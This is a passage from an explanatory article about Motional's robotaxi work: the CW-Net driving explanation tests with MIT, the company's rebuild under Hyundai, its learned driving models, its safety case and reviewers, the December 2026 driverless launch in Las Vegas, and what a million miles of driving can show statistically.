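The team then put CW-Net in a Motional test car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel, with an engineer and a researcher on board. A screen showed the planned path and the concepts as percentages. According to Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, the planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps, not the system Motional uses now.

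In one test the car kept stopping just before a zone for picking up and dropping off passengers. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and parked cars were nearby. The driver manually moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The value fell and the car drove on. This is good evidence that the parked cars were responsible. It doesn't show causal faithfulness, because the test used a variant of the design, described in a footnote in the preprint, in which the classifier ran alongside the planner and the decision did not depend on it.

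In a clearer case, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But just before each stop, the value for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped in the same place with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept values, so the cone was not the cause. The planner had treated an empty stretch of road like the scenes in its training data where a stopped vehicle was in the way. CW-Net can't explain why the planner treated that stretch this way. An earlier method from Kenny and Shah's group, which compared a scene with specific examples, might have given a clue.

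The cyclist test was the most worrying. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A driver watching only the car would have concluded that it handled cyclists well. Later analysis showed that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. A safety backstop, a separate set of rules that can override a learned driving decision, had stopped the car each time.

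The driver was right to be cautious, but the screen's warning was weaker than it seems. A planner without suitable inputs for cyclists would probably show a value near zero whether or not a cyclist was there, so the low value was informative only because the driver could see the cyclist through the windshield. The driver also couldn't tell from the value whether the planner was ignoring cyclists or the classifier was bad at naming them, which was settled only by the later analysis. The test also supports Motional keeping a backstop that doesn't depend on the learned planner, because the car would have hit the cyclist without one.

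### Whether the explanations help people

The tests had involved only one driver in three situations, so the team ran an online study with 120 participants to see whether explanations help people in general. Participants saw a reconstruction of the three tests from the driver's position. Some received CW-Net's explanation, and the others, as a control, received a generic one that took similar effort to read. They then rated how far they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken idea of why the car had acted as it did. In the first preprint, average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

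The test is also fairly easy to pass. Participants who read that the car had stopped for a parked vehicle would naturally agree less that it had stopped for a passenger zone. The study shows that people understood and believed the explanations, but they might have done the same with false ones. The preprint study didn't measure whether people knew what the car would do next, which is more useful to a safety driver.

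According to The Rundown, the *Nature* version includes one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts, and another with 99 participants that compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. That is a better comparison, because speed and steering also help people predict a car's movements. The concepts improved predictions, including during surprising events. The larger study's public-road recordings were made in Las Vegas with a person driving, so the concepts weren't controlling the car. None of the studies measured whether the explanations prevent crashes.

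The team's project page, as The Rundown reported it in September 2026, describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested in a limited number of situations and with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and a production version would have to avoid distracting them. In the cyclist test, the driver noticed the low value only after several runs on a closed course, where the same thing kept happening. On a public road, a driver might have only one chance to notice it and would have to look away from the road to read the screen.

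A driverless car has nobody behind the wheel to read the screen. Kenny and colleagues suggest that explanations could help passengers understand why a car is stuck or driving cautiously, but they didn't test this with passengers on the road. So far, the evidence best supports using the explanations in development. An engineer can study the values after a drive, without hurry, and the cone test shows how they can point to the next experiment. Tomov wrote that the explanation helped the researchers resolve that fault.

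## Running Motional through its rebuild and driverless launch, 2024 to December 2026

Aptiv, which owned half of Motional, stopped funding it in early 2024, and Hyundai kept the company in business. That spring Hyundai agreed to invest $475 million in Motional and to pay Aptiv $448 million for part of its stake. Hyundai had promised $2 billion in cash and services when Motional was founded. By January 2026 it had invested about $3.4 billion in all, according to Asia Business Daily's *Autonomous Driving That Prioritizes Customer Convenience and Safety Regulations*.

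Despite the rescue, Motional cut about 40% of its workforce in May 2024 and paused its commercial service, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). Its Uber passenger rides and its meal deliveries both ended that year.

Motional says it dropped its planned 2023 launch because the cars could drive safely but were too expensive to run profitably on a large scale, according to CFi.CN's *Motional AI加持现代制造 加速Robotaxi规模化* (2026). Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) gives this some support. It lists fully driverless Uber rides in Las Vegas in 2023 for riders chosen in advance, so the company could already remove the safety driver under favorable conditions. That is still far from opening the service to the public, and a company short of money has reason to prefer an explanation about cost to one about safety.

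Karl Iagnemma stepped down as chief executive on September 18, 2024, to become a senior adviser. Major became interim chief executive and remained chief technology officer (Motional, 2024). The board confirmed her as president and chief executive on June 12, 2025, and Motional (2025) credited her with creating driving software that put machine learning first. This software replaced much of a system whose first two generations she had been responsible for delivering. Fast Company has since named Motional one of the 100 best workplaces for innovators.

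### Large Driving Models

Older self-driving systems use a separate model or set of rules for each small part of driving, such as tracking a pedestrian or deciding when to yield. Motional is replacing many of these with a learned model it calls a Large Driving Model.

Motional has worked part by part toward end-to-end learning, which means training one model to go from sensor data to driving decisions. The company describes scaling up its network for predicting what other road users will do, and using a single model to track every relevant object around the car. In January 2026, Hyundai's *How Motional's Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible Reality* described the transition to end-to-end learning. Part of the training takes place in simulation, where the model tries maneuvers and learns from how they turn out. Major has compared training the model to coaching.

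One argument against the older design is that its rules cover only situations engineers anticipated. When the cars move to a new city, some of the rules fail, engineers add exceptions, and the exceptions begin to conflict. The older design also loses information between steps. If perception passes on only a pedestrian's position, size and speed, the planner can't consider that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. A larger model can keep such details, and engineers can adapt it to a new city mostly with new data.

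On a Hyundai podcast in March 2026, Major called the 1% of unusual driving cases the key to better performance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group's Autonomous Driving JV Motional*. Motional has also released a public dataset of rare driving situations to teach models to reason about them.

Pure end-to-end learning has a different weakness. If a single model turns sensor data directly into steering and the car swerves toward someone, engineers can't easily tell whether the model failed to detect the person or detected them and steered badly. They also can't test detection and decision-making separately, and retraining the model to fix one fault may cause another.

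Major favors using the larger models while keeping safety backstops and a way to see how the system works. The CW-Net research with MIT is an attempt to provide that visibility. Its cyclist test supports both parts of her approach, because a backstop stopped the car and engineers could trace the fault to the planner, which was separate from perception.

Motional's 2026 system is still a mixture. A diagram in the self-assessment shows perception, planning and control as separate parts. An independent emergency braking system runs alongside them with its own sensors and control hardware. It guards against collisions ahead of the car but would be much less useful against a bad lane change.

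### How the rivals have done

Other companies' results only partly support Major's argument. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began with something close to the older design and let learned models take over more of it with time. It now operates in 15 US cities, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). The older design could evidently be developed into a working service, at least by a company with enough money. Waymo raised $16 billion in a single round in February 2026, more than four times Hyundai's total investment in Motional by then.

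Of the large companies, Tesla is the closest to pure end-to-end learning. It offers driverless rides in five cities in Texas and three in Florida, so such a system can reach the public too. We can't judge from the number of cities whether the rides are as safe as Waymo's, which is the most important part of Major's argument.

Her emphasis on rare events looks stronger after California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, because some had entered closed lanes and construction zones. Waymo then suspended highway driving in all 15 of its markets and recalled the software in more than 4,400 cars (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Waymo was the most experienced company in the field, and road closures are not especially unusual. Motional has yet to show that its larger models would do better, since its public service does not use highways.

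The rebuilt software may make it cheaper to enter a new city, but every car still needs its sensors and computers. Motional says rapid expansion depends on cheaper parts and a new vehicle platform that it expects to develop with Hyundai, according to AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026). As her own service opens, Major describes profitable Level 4 driving as a problem that the industry has not solved, which means the difficulty that stopped the 2023 launch remains.

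### The safety case and its reviewers

Before it removed the safety driver, Motional built a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk in a particular use and place. Motional's *Safety Drives Us* divides the case into three parts.

The first is about the organization, including who may accept a risk and how employees can report concerns without retaliation. The second is about equipment. No single failure should create an unreasonable risk, and when something does fail, the car responds with anything from a controlled stop to full braking. The third is about driving itself. Motional tracks collisions, near misses, harsh maneuvers and compliance with traffic rules, and compares the car's performance with data from expert drivers and with crash statistics. *Safety Drives Us* names these measures but gives no scores or pass marks.

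In remote help, the person proposes and the computer chooses, which is the reverse of the lunar lander. A remote helper can offer guidance, such as avoiding a particular road, but can never drive the car. The car decides whether the guidance is safe and can ask for another solution. This is sensible because the helper's picture of the street may be delayed or incomplete, but a car that rejects good advice may stay stuck until someone comes to fetch it.

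The final decision to go driverless belonged to Motional's Safety Review Board, made up of leaders from across the company. TÜV SÜD, Uber and Hyundai reviewed the work first.

| Reviewer | What it examined | Interest in the launch |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD | Whether the safety-case program follows an industry best practice; the structure of the case and its supporting evidence | No share in the service, though assessors normally charge the company they assess |
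| Uber | Whether the case and program fit Uber's own safety guidelines | Earns money from the rides |
| Hyundai Motor Group | No details in *Safety Drives Us* | Majority owner, and maker of the car |

Motional itself published the accounts of these reviews. Uber separately said in March 2026 that the robotaxis met all its safety guidelines, but they still had safety drivers then.

TÜV SÜD's review carries the most weight because the other two reviewers are business partners. It confirmed that Motional's program conforms to a 2025 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Motional takes part in that group, and Uber has had an active role in it since early 2023, according to Uber's *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* (2025). The standard therefore comes from the industry it is used to assess. It covers how well a company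 argues and documents its safety case, so a company could meet it without outsiders knowing how often its cars are likely to crash. Waymo had already passed TÜV SÜD audits of its conformity to the consortium's practice and of its remote assistance, EVMagz reported.

Uber's approval is harder to weigh. Andrew Macdonald, its president, expects self-driving cars to become more profitable for Uber than human drivers, which gives the company a reason to approve them. But Uber doesn't need Motional in particular. It also signed a multi-year agreement with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in the week of Motional's March launch, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber And Motional Launch Commercial Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026). Uber could therefore have refused more easily than Hyundai, which had billions of dollars invested in Motional.

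### From supervised rides to driverless ones

In late 2025 Motional set up a supervised ride service in Las Vegas for its own employees. It was also testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and Major rode in one that December, as she wrote in *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas* (2026).

Public rides resumed on March 13, 2026, through Uber and with a safety driver. In *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026), Major described this as a phase for collecting customer feedback. Motional said the cars served hundreds of pickup and drop-off points, including the large casino hotels. Hotel entrances are difficult for robotaxis because of the taxis, luggage and people stepping out between cars, so practice there with a safety driver was useful.

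On December 2, 2026, less than nine months later, Motional removed the safety driver and opened its driverless service to the public. At the start, Uber customers had access to fewer than two dozen driverless cars. They run between selected places on the Strip, downtown and in shopping districts, and do not go to the airport or use highways. Motional expects its whole fleet, including test cars, to number in the hundreds by the end of the year.

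Booking works much as it did in the 2022 pilot. Customers pay the ordinary fare and can use the app's settings to improve their chance of getting a robotaxi. Inside the car, a touchscreen shows passengers the route and what the sensors detect, in a choice of four languages.

Motional has no app of its own. Major told The New York Times that she wanted people to get the rides "in an ordinary way", TechSpot reports. Selling rides through a partner also spares Motional the cost of finding customers, but leaves it dependent on a company that sells its rivals' rides as well. Those rivals were already charging for rides in Las Vegas, Zoox since August and Waymo since September. Major declined to name Motional's next city.

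Starting small makes sense for safety. Leaving out highways avoids the fastest traffic, and a fault is easier to deal with in twenty cars than in thousands. But Motional loses some of the best business, because airport trips are in high demand. Evidence about safety will also build up slowly.

### What a million miles can show

Motional reports more than a million autonomous miles in Las Vegas. To see how much such a number could prove, suppose that a driverless car had covered a million miles and nobody had died. If deaths happen at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

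e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For a million miles, this 95% upper bound is 3 deaths per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. NHTSA estimates that the US road death rate in 2024 was about 1.2 per 100 million miles. So a million miles without a death can't rule out a car 250 times as deadly as ordinary traffic, or one far safer. Lowering the upper bound to 1.2 would take 250 million miles without a death.

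Motional's real miles are weaker evidence of safety than the hypothetical ones. In its self-assessment, the company claims more than 2 million autonomous miles "without an at-fault incident", but it has not disclosed how many were driverless. The total includes miles with safety drivers, who are there to prevent crashes. It also covers several generations of vehicles, so some of the miles are little evidence of how the rebuilt software performs.

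Kim (2026), in *Motional Driverless Robotaxis Log '80 Trips Around the Earth' Accident-Free*, seems to use the same total, since 80 trips around the Earth is about 2 million miles, but claims that driverless cars had no accidents at all over that distance. Motional's own claim does not rule out crashes that the company blames on others. Companies must report certain crashes of self-driving cars to NHTSA, and those reports are a better basis for judging the record than a company's own view of who was at fault.

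Waymo is the only one of these companies with a driverless record on the scale the calculation requires. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published by Fortune in November 2026, reported that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference this large over that distance is very unlikely to be luck. However, Waymo did the analysis itself, and its choice of comparable drivers affects the result. There is less evidence on deaths. The formula for a record with no events doesn't apply, because Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles.

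Waymo's miles are not evidence of Motional's safety, because Motional uses different software and sensors. If two dozen Motional cars each drove 150 miles a day, they would take about nine months to drive their first million driverless miles and about 190 years to reach 250 million. A much larger fleet could reach 250 million within a few years, but Motional would have to deploy it before having the evidence about deaths. Data on injury crashes will be informative much sooner, if Motional publishes its driverless miles separately from its supervised ones.
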